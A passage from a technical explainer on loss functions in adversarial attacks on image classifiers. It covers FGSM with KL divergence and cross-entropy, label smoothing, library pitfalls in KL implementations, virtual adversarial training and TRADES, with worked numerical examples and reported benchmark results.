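where $H(q,p)$ is the cross-entropy and $H(q)$ is the entropy of the reference, a measure of how uncertain it is. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, explain the divergence in terms of codes. If someone designs the shortest possible code for outcomes that follow $p$, but the outcomes actually follow $q$, each message will be longer than necessary, and the divergence is the average number of extra bits.

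A one-hot label has no uncertainty, so its entropy is zero. The true class contributes $1 \cdot \log 1 = 0$. Every other class contributes $0 \cdot \log 0$, which counts as zero because $t \log t$ approaches zero as $t$ does. Only the cross-entropy remains:

$$\text{KL}(e_y\|p) = -\log p_y .$$

For the four-pixel image, where the true class had a probability of 0.547, the cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence are both 0.604 nats, or 0.87 bits. An attack that maximises the KL divergence from the true label is therefore the same as the ordinary cross-entropy attack.

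The gradients agree even when the label is not one-hot. Cross-entropy and KL divergence then differ by $H(q)$, which is positive but depends only on the label, so changing the image does not affect it. Chyou, Su and Hsu (2023), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model*, note that the two have the same gradient, and Wang and colleagues drop $H(q)$ as a constant. The gradients match only if $q$ stays fixed while the image changes. If an attacker recomputed $q$ from each perturbed image and differentiated through it, $H(q)$ would change too and the gradients would differ.

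### The gradient at the logits

The earlier example used $p - e_y$ as the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, without proof. The derivation is short and works for any fixed reference $q$. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the entries of $q$ add up to 1,

$$H(q,p) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k q_k z_k .$$

Differentiating the first term with respect to $z_k$ gives $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. The other term gives $-q_k$. So

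$$\frac{\partial H(q,p)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k ,$$

and for a one-hot label the gradient is $p - e_y$. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) gives this general form and notes that every entry lies between −1 and 1. The formula holds for any network architecture, as *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) points out, because it comes only from the softmax and the cross-entropy.

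The four-pixel image, with logits 1.5, 1.0 and 0, provides a numerical check of the gradient $p - e_y = (-0.453, 0.332, 0.122)$. Raising the first logit to 1.51 lowers the loss from 0.6041 to 0.5996, a fall of 0.0045, which matches the $0.453 \times 0.01$ predicted from the first entry. Brightening the first pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the logits to 1.52, 0.99 and 0 and lowers the loss by 0.0123, close to the 0.0124 predicted from that pixel's derivative of −1.238.

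By the chain rule, the input gradient is the sum of the gradients of the logits, each multiplied by its entry in $p - e_y$. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) writes it as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

Because $1 - p_y$ is the total probability of the wrong classes, this is also

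$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y) .$$

An untargeted attack thus tries to close the gap between the true class and every wrong class at once, weighting each gap by the wrong class's current probability. In the example, the pixel weights were $(-3, 3, -2, 1)$ for the gap between classes 2 and 1 and $(-2, 1, -3, 1)$ for the gap between classes 3 and 1. Multiplying them by the probabilities of classes 2 and 3, 0.332 and 0.122, and adding gives $(-1.238, 1.116, -1.029, 0.453)$, the same gradient as before. Class 2, the runner-up, counts almost three times as much as class 3, although the attack has no specified target.

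### Why many measures give the same step

Suppose an attacker replaces $-\log p_y$ with some other function $\phi(p_y)$ that falls as $p_y$ rises. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x \phi(p_y) = \phi'(p_y)\, \nabla_x p_y = \underbrace{-\,p_y\,\phi'(p_y)}_{c} \; \nabla_x L ,$$

because $\nabla_x L = -\nabla_x p_y / p_y$. If the slope $\phi'$ is negative, then $c$ is a positive number. It multiplies every pixel's derivative by the same amount, so no derivative changes sign, and in exact arithmetic FGSM produces the same image. The $L_2$ step does too, because dividing by the length of the gradient cancels $c$.

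This covers a large family of measures. An f-divergence is any measure of the form

$$D_f(q\|p) = \sum_i p_i \, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right) ,$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. The KL divergence is the case $f(t) = t \log t$. With a one-hot reference, the ratio $q_i/p_i$ is $1/p_y$ for the true class and 0 for all the others, so

$$D_f(e_y\|p) = p_y\, f(1/p_y) + (1 - p_y)\, f(0) .$$

Nothing on the right depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. If $f(0)$ is finite and $f$ is not a straight line around 1, this expression is a convex function of $p_y$ that is positive below $p_y = 1$ and zero there. It must therefore slope downwards all the way, and FGSM takes the same step for every such divergence. For the four-pixel image, some common choices give:

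| Measure | As a function of $p_y$ | Value at $p_y = 0.547$ | Multiplier $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | $-\log p_y$ | 0.604 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | $1 - p_y$ | 0.453 | 0.547 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | $1 - \sqrt{p_y}$ | 0.261 | 0.370 |
| Chi-squared divergence | $1/p_y - 1$ | 0.830 | 1.830 |

The same reasoning applies to at least one loss that is not a divergence. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made what they called a slight variation to FGSM, using $\log(1 - p_y)$, the logarithm of the total probability of the wrong classes, for untargeted attacks. This loss is always negative, but it rises as $p_y$ falls, and its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $c = p_y/(1-p_y)$. Since $c$ is positive, the gradient's sign is unchanged, and their one-step attack is the original FGSM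 in exact arithmetic.

The multiplier does matter to an attack that uses the size of the gradient. At $p_y = 0.999$, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the true logit is only −0.001, while that of $\log(1 - p_y)$ is −0.999. An optimiser whose steps are proportional to the gradient would hardly move with the cross-entropy but would move much further with $\log(1 - p_y)$. Computers also round very small gradients to zero, so the choice of loss can matter even for FGSM. In an objective like Szegedy's, which adds a penalty for the size of the perturbation, multiplying the loss by $c$ changes its weight relative to the penalty.

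### Reversed divergence and squared error

The KL divergence is not symmetric. Reversing it gives

$$\text{KL}(p\|e_y) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{(e_y)_i} ,$$

which divides by zero for every wrong class. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so each of those terms is infinite. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, follows the same convention: its function for $x \log(x/y)$ returns 0 when $x$ is zero and infinity when $x$ is positive and $y$ is zero. The reversed divergence is therefore infinite for every image, perturbed or not, and an attacker cannot climb it. In terms of f-divergences, it is the case $f(t) = -\log t$, for which $f(0)$ is infinite.

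Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when training classifiers on data with many wrong labels. They used the reversed cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, and replaced $\log 0$ with a negative constant $A$. With a one-hot label, this loss equals $|A|(1 - p_y)$, a multiple of the total variation distance. Their formula for its gradient with respect to the logits simplifies to $|A|\,p_y\,(p - e_y)$, so FGSM would again take the usual step.

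Applying the same fix to the full reversed KL divergence gives $|A|(1-p_y) - H(p)$. The entropy of the prediction, $H(p)$, changes with the image and depends on how probability is distributed among the wrong classes, so the step can differ from FGSM's.

Squared error has the same complication:

$$\|p - e_y\|_2^2 = (1 - p_y)^2 + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i^2 .$$

For a given $p_y$, this is larger when one wrong class has most of the remaining probability than when several classes share it. In the four-pixel example, its derivatives with respect to the logits are $(-0.361, 0.301, 0.060)$, so the weight on class 2 is five times the weight on class 3, compared with 2.7 times for cross-entropy. This makes no difference to the original four pixels, because each of them affects both gaps in the same direction.

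The choice between cross-entropy and squared error would matter for a fifth pixel with weights of 0, 1 and −4 on the three logits, if a constant added to each logit kept the starting values at 1.5, 1.0 and 0. Brightening this pixel raises the class 2 logit and lowers the class 3 logit four times as fast. The loss derivative with respect to the pixel is $0.332 - 4 \times 0.122 = -0.156$ under cross-entropy and $0.301 - 4 \times 0.060 = 0.062$ under squared error, so FGSM darkens the pixel under cross-entropy and brightens it under squared error. Squared error isn't necessarily the worse choice here, since it puts relatively more weight on the class closest to overtaking the true one. With only two classes, the two losses always agree on the sign, because the squared error is then $2(1-p_y)^2$, which falls as $p_y$ rises, just as cross-entropy does.

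### When the label is smoothed

Many networks learn from labels that are not quite one-hot. In label smoothing, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* proposed, the trainer takes a small share $\alpha$ of the probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$q = (1 - \alpha)\, e_y + \frac{\alpha}{K}\,(1, \dots, 1) .$$

Label smoothing is meant to stop the network from becoming overconfident. Cross-entropy with a one-hot label keeps falling as the true logit grows, so training keeps pushing that logit up. With a smoothed label, the loss is lowest at $p = q$ and rises if the true logit grows further. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes this as an extra term that opposes growth in the margin between the true logit and the others. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ improved accuracy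 by about 0.2 percentage points.

If a loss rises on both sides of its minimum, an attacker who increases it can make the model favor the correct class more. The derivative of the loss with respect to the true logit is $p_y - q_y$. With a one-hot label, this is never positive, so raising the loss always means pushing the true logit down. With a smoothed label, it is positive whenever $p_y$ is greater than $q_y$, and raising the loss can then push the true logit up.

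Take two classes with $q = (0.9, 0.1)$ and a prediction of $p = (0.99, 0.01)$. The derivatives with respect to the logits are $(0.09, -0.09)$, so climbing the divergence raises the true class's logit and lowers the other. The values along the way are:

| Prediction $p$ | $\text{KL}(q\Vert p)$ | Position |
|---|---|---|
| (0.999, 0.001) | 0.367 | more confident and still correct |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.144 | starting point |
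| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | minimum |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.368 | decision boundary |

The divergence from the smoothed label is almost the same at the decision boundary as at a prediction of 99.9% for the correct class. To reach a wrong answer, the attacker would first have to lower the divergence to zero and then raise it again, but the gradient at the starting point leads away from the wrong answer. With two classes, the input gradient is $(p_y - q_y)\,\nabla_x(z_y - z_{\text{other}})$. A one-hot label changes the factor $p_y - q_y$ to $p_y - 1$, which has the opposite sign here, so the smoothed label reverses the perturbation at every pixel with a nonzero derivative.

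*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) shows where the second slope comes from. With $t$ as the true logit minus the other one, the two-class smoothed loss, for a share $s$ of probability on the wrong class, is

$$(1 - 2s)\,\log(1 + e^{-t}) + s \,\log(2 + 2\cosh t) .$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, scaled down. The second is symmetric in $t$, so it grows with the gap between the logits regardless of which class is ahead. In the example, $s$ is 0.1 and the minimum is at $t = \log 9 = 2.2$. The prediction of 0.99 is at $t = 4.6$, well past the minimum, where the loss increases with $t$.

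The effect is less clear-cut with more classes. For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the smoothed label gives 0.91 to the true class and 0.01 to each of the rest. Suppose the prediction is 0.95 for the true class, 0.05 for one rival and almost 0 for the others. The derivatives are then 0.04 for the true class, 0.04 for the rival and −0.01 for each of the other eight. The attack pushes the logits of the true class and the rival up and the other eight down. Whether $p_y$ rises or falls depends on how the pixels affect the logits.

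This mistake is easy to make because Goodfellow and colleagues defined FGSM in terms of the cost used to train the network. Anyone who applies that definition literally to a network trained on smoothed labels will attack it with the smoothed loss. Training draws the predictions towards $q$, where the gradient of that loss is zero, so the test can make the network look much more robust than it is. Using the one-hot label for the attack avoids this problem, however the network was trained.

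### Lowering the divergence from a chosen label

In a targeted attack, the reference is the one-hot label of the class $t$ that the attacker wants, and the attacker lowers the divergence instead of raising it. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, write this as FGSM with a minus sign and with $t$ in place of $y$:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big) .$$

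Lowering $\text{KL}(e_t\|p)$ means raising $\log p_t$, the form of the objective used in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025). At the logits, the attack moves along $e_t - p$, which raises the target's logit and lowers all the others, including those of wrong classes that an untargeted attack would have raised. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggests picking the target at random or using the class with the lowest predicted probability.

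On the four-pixel image, targeting class 2 gives the same perturbation as the untargeted attack, and the classifier switches to class 2. For class 3, the least likely class, the gradient of $\log p_3$ is $(-0.762, -0.116, -1.971, 0.547)$. The sign at the second pixel is now negative because that pixel mainly supports class 2. The new image is $(0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6)$, with logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.2. The probability of class 3 rises from 0.122 to 0.168, but the classifier still predicts class 1, so the attack causes no error with the same budget.

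Confidence also affects targeted and untargeted attacks differently. When $p_y$ is close to 1, $p - e_y$ is close to zero, whereas $e_t - p$ is close to −1 for the true class and +1 for the target. Liu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy in their untargeted attack but kept it in the targeted one.

### Two coding errors

Software libraries order the arguments of the KL divergence differently. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.losses.KLD* takes the true label first and the prediction second, matching the notation $\text{KL}(q\|p)$. PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* takes the prediction first, as log-probabilities, and then the label. This reverses the mathematical order, and the documentation includes a warning about it because users found it confusing. PyTorch's *Fix the kl_div docs* explains that the developers kept this order for consistency with the library's other losses.

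Suppose an attacker passes PyTorch the one-hot label first and the predicted probabilities second. The function treats the label as if it were a list of log-probabilities and computes

$$\sum_i p_i \big(\log p_i - (e_y)_i\big) = -H(p) - p_y .$$

The swapped call returns a finite value with a usable gradient and raises no error. With two classes, the slope of that value with respect to $p_y$ is $\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y} - 1$, which is positive once $p_y$ exceeds $e/(1+e)$, or about 0.731. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability above this threshold, FGSM makes it more confident. On less certain images, FGSM works as intended. The four-pixel image is one of these, and the swapped call gives the right sign at all four pixels, so a quick test of the signs would not reveal the mistake. The returned value of −1.50 does reveal it, because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

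Other libraries can hide swapped arguments in a different way. The documentation for Flux's *kldivergence*, a Julia function, includes an example with one-hot labels and a uniform prediction over two classes. The divergence is $\log 2$ with the arguments in the right order. Swapping them makes it infinite, but Flux by default adds a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so the function returns about 17.3, which looks like an ordinary large loss.

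Omitting the logarithm does not change the FGSM perturbation. If the attacker passes the arguments to PyTorch's KL-divergence function in the right order but uses probabilities instead of log-probabilities, the function returns $-p_y$ for a one-hot label. This is not the true divergence, but it falls as $p_y$ rises, so the gradient has the correct signs. PyTorch's default setting averages over classes as well as images, so it does not return the true divergence either. It also preserves the signs, because it only divides the gradient by a constant.

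The other common error concerns $0 \cdot \log 0$. Mathematically the product counts as zero, but a computer evaluates $\log 0$ as minus infinity, and zero times infinity as "not a number" (NaN). One such term turns the whole sum into NaN, and a one-hot label has $K-1$ of them. In the forum thread *Kullbach-Leibler implementation*, a user asks why PyTorch's function works with one-hot labels at all, and the answer is that the code checks for zeros and returns 0 for those terms. According to another thread, *KL divergence returns NaN on mps*, this check failed on Apple's graphics hardware with PyTorch 1.13 for the label $(0, 0, 1)$ and a uniform prediction. The correct answer is $\log 3$, about 1.10.

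In handwritten code, the effect on the attack depends on how the programmer writes the formula. If the code computes $q_i(\log q_i - \log p_i)$, the loss is NaN, but its derivative with respect to $\log p_i$ is still $-q_i$, so backpropagation gives the right gradient. If the code computes $q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$, the derivative of the logarithm at zero is infinite, and multiplying it by $q_i = 0$ gives NaN. Backpropagation through the softmax spreads this NaN to the gradient of every logit, and then to that of every pixel. If the sign function returns 0 for NaN, as some do, FGSM returns the original image and the classifier appears to have resisted the attack.

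For a one-hot label, an attacker can avoid both errors by computing $-z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ directly from the logits, as a standard cross-entropy function does.

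## Replacing the true label with the model's own prediction

An attacker who follows FGSM as described so far needs to know the true label. Virtual adversarial training removes that requirement by taking the model's prediction for the unchanged image as the reference. The attacker then looks for the perturbation that changes the prediction most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

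Unlike the divergence from a one-hot label, this objective differs from cross-entropy with the true label and can produce a different perturbation. It works on unlabelled images. In training, it also avoids label leaking, in which a network learns to infer the true label from the perturbation.

### A loss that is flat at the starting image

The derivative of the divergence with respect to the logits is again the prediction minus the reference, here $p(x+\delta) - p(x)$, which is zero at $\delta = 0$. By the chain rule, every entry of the input gradient is also zero, so FGSM returns the original image, however vulnerable the model is. This happens because the unchanged image is a minimum of the divergence, which is never negative and starts at zero. A smooth function has zero gradient at such a minimum. In practice, rounding errors may make some derivatives slightly nonzero, and the sign function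 would turn these into full-sized changes that have little to do with the loss.

An attacker who doesn't have the true label can treat the predicted class as the true one and run ordinary FGSM. For the four-pixel image, this gives the same perturbation as before. But to maximise the divergence from the full predicted distribution, the attacker has to use the curvature of the loss.

Let $\Delta_k$ be the change in logit $k$ that a perturbation causes. Substituting the softmax into the divergence gives

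$$\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) = \log \sum_k p_k e^{\Delta_k} - \sum_k p_k \Delta_k ,$$

where $p$ is the original prediction. Expanding the logarithm for small changes, the first-order terms cancel, and what remains is half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. This makes sense, because adding the same amount to every logit has zero variance and leaves the softmax output unchanged. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, then $\Delta \approx J\delta$ and

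$$\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta, \qquad H = J^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)J .$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at $\delta = 0$. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) shows that, for logistic regression with weights $w$ and an $L_2$ budget $\varepsilon$, the largest value of this expression is $\frac{1}{2}p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$. Halving the budget therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter, but only halves the predicted increase in the ordinary loss under FGSM.

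On the four-pixel image, the FGSM step with the true label changes the logits by −0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their variance is 0.181, so the approximation gives a divergence of 0.0905. The exact value is 0.0910, which happens to be the largest divergence any perturbation in the box can reach.

### A small random start and one power iteration

Under an $L_2$ budget, the perturbation that maximises $\delta^\top H\delta$ points along the dominant eigenvector of $H$. An eigenvector is a direction that $H$ stretches without turning, and the dominant one is stretched most. The perturbation also uses the whole budget because the Hessian of this divergence has no negative eigenvalues, as Suzuki and Sato (2020) note in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*. Computing the dominant eigenvector is difficult because $H$ is large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $H$ has over nine million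 entries, and the time to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of input values.

Miyato and colleagues avoid building $H$ at all. They start from a random direction $d$ of length 1 and repeatedly replace it with $Hd$, rescaled to length 1. This procedure is called power iteration. Each multiplication stretches the part of $d$ along the dominant eigenvector more than the rest, so $d$ turns towards it, unless the random start happens to be exactly perpendicular. The product $Hd$ comes from a finite difference, meaning the difference between two gradients taken a short distance $\xi$ apart:

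$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d) - \nabla_r D(0)}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d)}{\xi} ,$$

where $D(r)$ is the divergence at the image $x + r$. The zero gradient that defeated FGSM is now convenient, because it saves a computation. The division by $\xi$ doesn't matter either, since rescaling removes it. The whole method is short:

```
1.  q = p(x), held fixed
2.  d = random direction of length 1
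3.  g = gradient of KL(q ‖ p(x + r)) with respect to r, at r = ξd
4.  d = g / ‖g‖₂
5.  repeat steps 3 and 4 if more power iterations are wanted
output: δ = εd
```

Miyato and colleagues used $\xi = 10^{-6}$ throughout and were surprised to find that a single power iteration was enough for good results. Part of the reason may be that $H$, like $\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$, has at most $K-1$ nonzero eigenvalues for $K$ classes. With ten classes, at most nine independent directions out of 3,072 have a second-order effect, and multiplying $d$ by $H$ once removes every component outside them. For the four-pixel image, the two nonzero eigenvalues are 5.02 and 0.39. If $d$ starts as a change to the first pixel alone, one iteration gives $(0.622, -0.592, 0.464, -0.217)$, and the exact eigenvector is $(0.621, -0.586, 0.473, -0.219)$.

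Finding the perturbation takes one forward pass for the reference, then a forward and a backward pass per iteration. With a single iteration, that is one more forward pass than FGSM needs. A training update with $n$ power iterations needs $n + 2$ backward passes, and Miyato and colleagues put the computation at no more than three times that of ordinary training. They treat the perturbation as a constant when they update the weights. In their 2015 experiments, also differentiating through the perturbation made the gradient volatile and the regularisation worse.

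Maximizing $\delta^\top H\delta$ has no equally simple solution under an $L_\infty$ budget. The expression contains products of the changes to different pixels, so the best sign for one pixel depends on the signs of the others.

### The tie between a perturbation and its opposite

Replacing $\delta$ with $-\delta$ leaves $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ unchanged. To second order, a perturbation that lowers the model's confidence in its prediction therefore has the same objective value as the opposite perturbation, which raises that confidence. The random start determines which of the two power iteration returns.

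In the four-pixel image, if the start brightens the first pixel and the attacker then changes every pixel by 0.1 according to the signs of the iteration's result, those signs are the opposite of FGSM's. The probability of the correct class rises from 0.547 to 0.737, and the divergence is 0.085. A start that darkens the first pixel leads to FGSM's own perturbation, which has a similar divergence of 0.091 but switches the prediction to class 2. Taking more gradient steps after the first start does not help, because the gradient keeps pointing towards the same corner of the box.

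The third-order term breaks the tie. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, proved that for logistic regression and a small enough $\varepsilon$, the larger divergence always lies towards the decision boundary. If $p > \frac{1}{2}$ is the probability of the predicted class, then

$$\text{KL}_{\text{towards}} - \text{KL}_{\text{away}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,p(1-p)(2p-1)\,\varepsilon^3\|w\|_2^3 + \text{smaller terms}.$$

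Every factor is positive, so moving towards the boundary increases the divergence more than moving the same distance away from it. The sigmoid is steeper near the boundary, so the same change in the logit changes the probability more in that direction. With $p = 0.9$ and a change of 0.5 in the logit, the divergence is 0.0129 towards the boundary and 0.0099 away from it.

Kim and colleagues extend the proof to two-class ReLU networks, because such a network is linear in a small region around almost any image. They must also assume that following the gradient from that region eventually reaches the boundary, and they acknowledge that in deep networks the computed direction can point away from it.

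The result also depends on having only two classes. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a perturbation affects only the first logit. Lowering that logit by 0.5 makes the model wrong, with a divergence of 0.0288. Raising it by 0.5 makes the model more confident in the right answer but gives a larger divergence, 0.0307, so even exact maximisation would choose the perturbation that doesn't help the attacker.

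Kim and colleagues address this problem by evaluating the divergence at both $\delta$ and $-\delta$ and keeping the larger. They tested this together with another technique, which trains the classifier on artificial samples near the decision boundary, so it is hard to tell how much the change itself helps. The combined method raised accuracy from 67.0% to 96.3% on MNIST with 20 labelled images, but only from 85.1% to 85.3% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels.

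### Learning from unlabelled images

Miyato and colleagues designed their perturbation mainly to train classifiers whose predictions change smoothly around each image, rather than to attack them. They hoped such classifiers would generalise better. Virtual adversarial training minimises the cross-entropy on the labelled images plus a multiple of the average divergence $\text{KL}(p(x)\|p(x+\delta))$ over all images, labelled or not. It therefore suits semi-supervised learning, where only a few images have labels.

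If images of the same class form clusters, training with this penalty pushes the decision boundary into the empty space between clusters, because a boundary that runs through a cluster produces large divergences for the images near the boundary. The few labelled images then determine which class each cluster belongs to.

Miyato and colleagues also trained networks with random perturbations of the same size to test whether the direction of the perturbation mattered. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, the test error was 6.81% for random perturbations and 1.36% for virtual adversarial ones. The corresponding errors were 18.56% and 14.87% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and 8.41% and 6.83% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with 1,000 labels. With a larger network and an added penalty on uncertain predictions, virtual adversarial training reached 13.15% on CIFAR-10 and 4.28% on SVHN,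 compared with previous bests of 16.55% and 5.43%. On MNIST, several methods based on generative models still did better than virtual adversarial training.

The method also helped when every image had a label. On MNIST, the error was 1.11% for ordinary training, 0.79% for training on FGSM examples and 0.64% for virtual adversarial training. These errors were measured on unmodified images, so they are weak evidence of how the networks would perform under attack.

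Suzuki and Sato pointed out that the penalty only smooths predictions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each image, and that a larger $\varepsilon$ risks crossing into another class. They replaced the added perturbation with transformations such as shifting, warping and recolouring, and searched for the settings that change the prediction most. The gradient is again zero at the settings that leave the image unchanged, and the same random start and power iteration solve this problem.

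### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used the same divergence to defend against attacks. They split a classifier's error under attack into two parts: the share of images that it gets wrong without any attack, and the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

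$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_y(x)}_{\text{accuracy}} + \beta \underbrace{\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)}_{\text{smoothness}}\Big]$$

Only the accuracy term uses the label. The smoothness term pushes the decision boundary away from the images, whether or not the model classifies them correctly, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues, who write $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$, proved that a version of this objective bounds the error under attack for two classes, but the extension to more classes is a heuristic.

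A toy example shows why a balance may be necessary. Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, and let the correct label alternate between two classes in intervals of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that learns the pattern makes no errors without an attack, but it gets every input wrong under attack, because an attacker can move each one into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

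To find $\delta$, TRADES runs PGD with sign steps on the smoothness term. The gradient of this term is zero at the original image, so Zhang and colleagues first add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 0.031 and the step size 0.007, so the noise does little except set the signs of the first step. To second order, the noise is as likely to start the search towards greater confidence as towards an error.

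In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured smoothness with the cross-entropy between the two predictions. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) writes TRADES with the KL divergence. The two versions give the same gradient for finding $\delta$ but different gradients for updating the weights, because the entropy of $p(x)$ depends on the weights but not on $\delta$. The cross-entropy version also encourages the network to be confident on clean images.

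Raising $\beta$, which sets the balance between the two terms, from 0.1 to 5 lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised its robust accuracy, measured with 20-step PGD, from 26.5% to 50.6%. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. With a larger network and $\beta = 6$, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for earlier adversarial training that used PGD and the true label. A TRADES entry won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions.

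### Which loss finds better training examples

TRADES differs from label-based adversarial training in both the loss that the attacker maximises and the loss that the network minimises. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gowal and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, combining each training loss with three attack losses: cross-entropy with the true label, KL divergence from the clean prediction, and the margin loss, which is the largest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the true class. They repeated the experiments with 500,000 additional unlabelled images, using labels supplied by an ordinary classifier.

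They measured robust accuracy with a strong combination of attacks, including two from AutoAttack, a standard suite for testing defences.

| Weight update | Loss for finding examples | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-based | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Label-based | KL divergence | 88.21% | 48.53% | 91.86% | 56.89% |
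| Label-based | Margin | 85.12% | 48.79% | 90.01% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 52.76% | 89.12% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 51.28% | 86.88% | 57.82% |

Cross-entropy gave higher robust accuracy than KL divergence in three of the four comparisons. The exception was TRADES with the extra images, where KL divergence led by 0.47 points. Over ten runs of label-based training with cross-entropy, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point. The other rows come from the better of two runs. The gaps of 2.27 and 1.52 points under label-based training are therefore convincing, but the smaller gaps under TRADES are less so.

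With label-based updates, KL examples also left clean accuracy 3.4 points higher on the original dataset. One would expect weaker training examples to produce higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. The tie between $\delta$ and $-\delta$ is one possible explanation, since some searches will end at an image that the network classifies more confidently than before. Another is that if the network misclassifies a training image, moving away from its prediction can correct the mistake. Gowal and colleagues did not test either explanation.

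The margin loss did badly for a different reason. Label-based training with margin examples seemed to do best on the original dataset, with 54.7% robust accuracy under a weaker attack (40 steps of PGD on the margin loss), but the stronger attacks lowered this to 48.8%. Gowal and colleagues interpret the drop as gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but following the network's gradients fails to find them.

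### Recent changes to the divergence

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, looked at what the smoothness term does to the weights. Training differentiates the divergence through both predictions, the clean one and the perturbed one. They showed that the gradient through the perturbed prediction is that of a cross-entropy with $p(x)$ as the label, and that the gradient through the clean prediction is that of a weighted squared error:

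$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} p_j\, p_k \,(\Delta_j - \Delta_k)^2 ,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is again the change in logit $j$. This sum equals half the variance of the logit changes, the same quantity as in the second-order approximation of the divergence. An attacker holds $p(x)$ fixed and so uses only the cross-entropy part, which means that the decomposition matters for training and leaves the attack as it was.

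Cui and colleagues then altered the squared error. They let its gradient reach the perturbed prediction as well, made the weights $p_j p_k$ more even, and replaced each image's own weights with averages for its class. They tested the changes one after another on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Smoothness loss | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
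| The same loss, written in two parts | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Gradient through both predictions in the squared error | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| More even weights | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| Class-average weights | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The first two rows are mathematically equivalent, so the 0.33-point difference in their clean accuracy roughly indicates the noise. By that standard, letting the gradient through made no clear difference to adversarial training, and most of the improvement came from the weights. The full method gained 2.9 points of clean accuracy and 1.6 points of robust accuracy over the plain divergence. Combined with other training techniques, it set new records for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. An earlier version of the work, *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, introduced the decomposition and the class averages.

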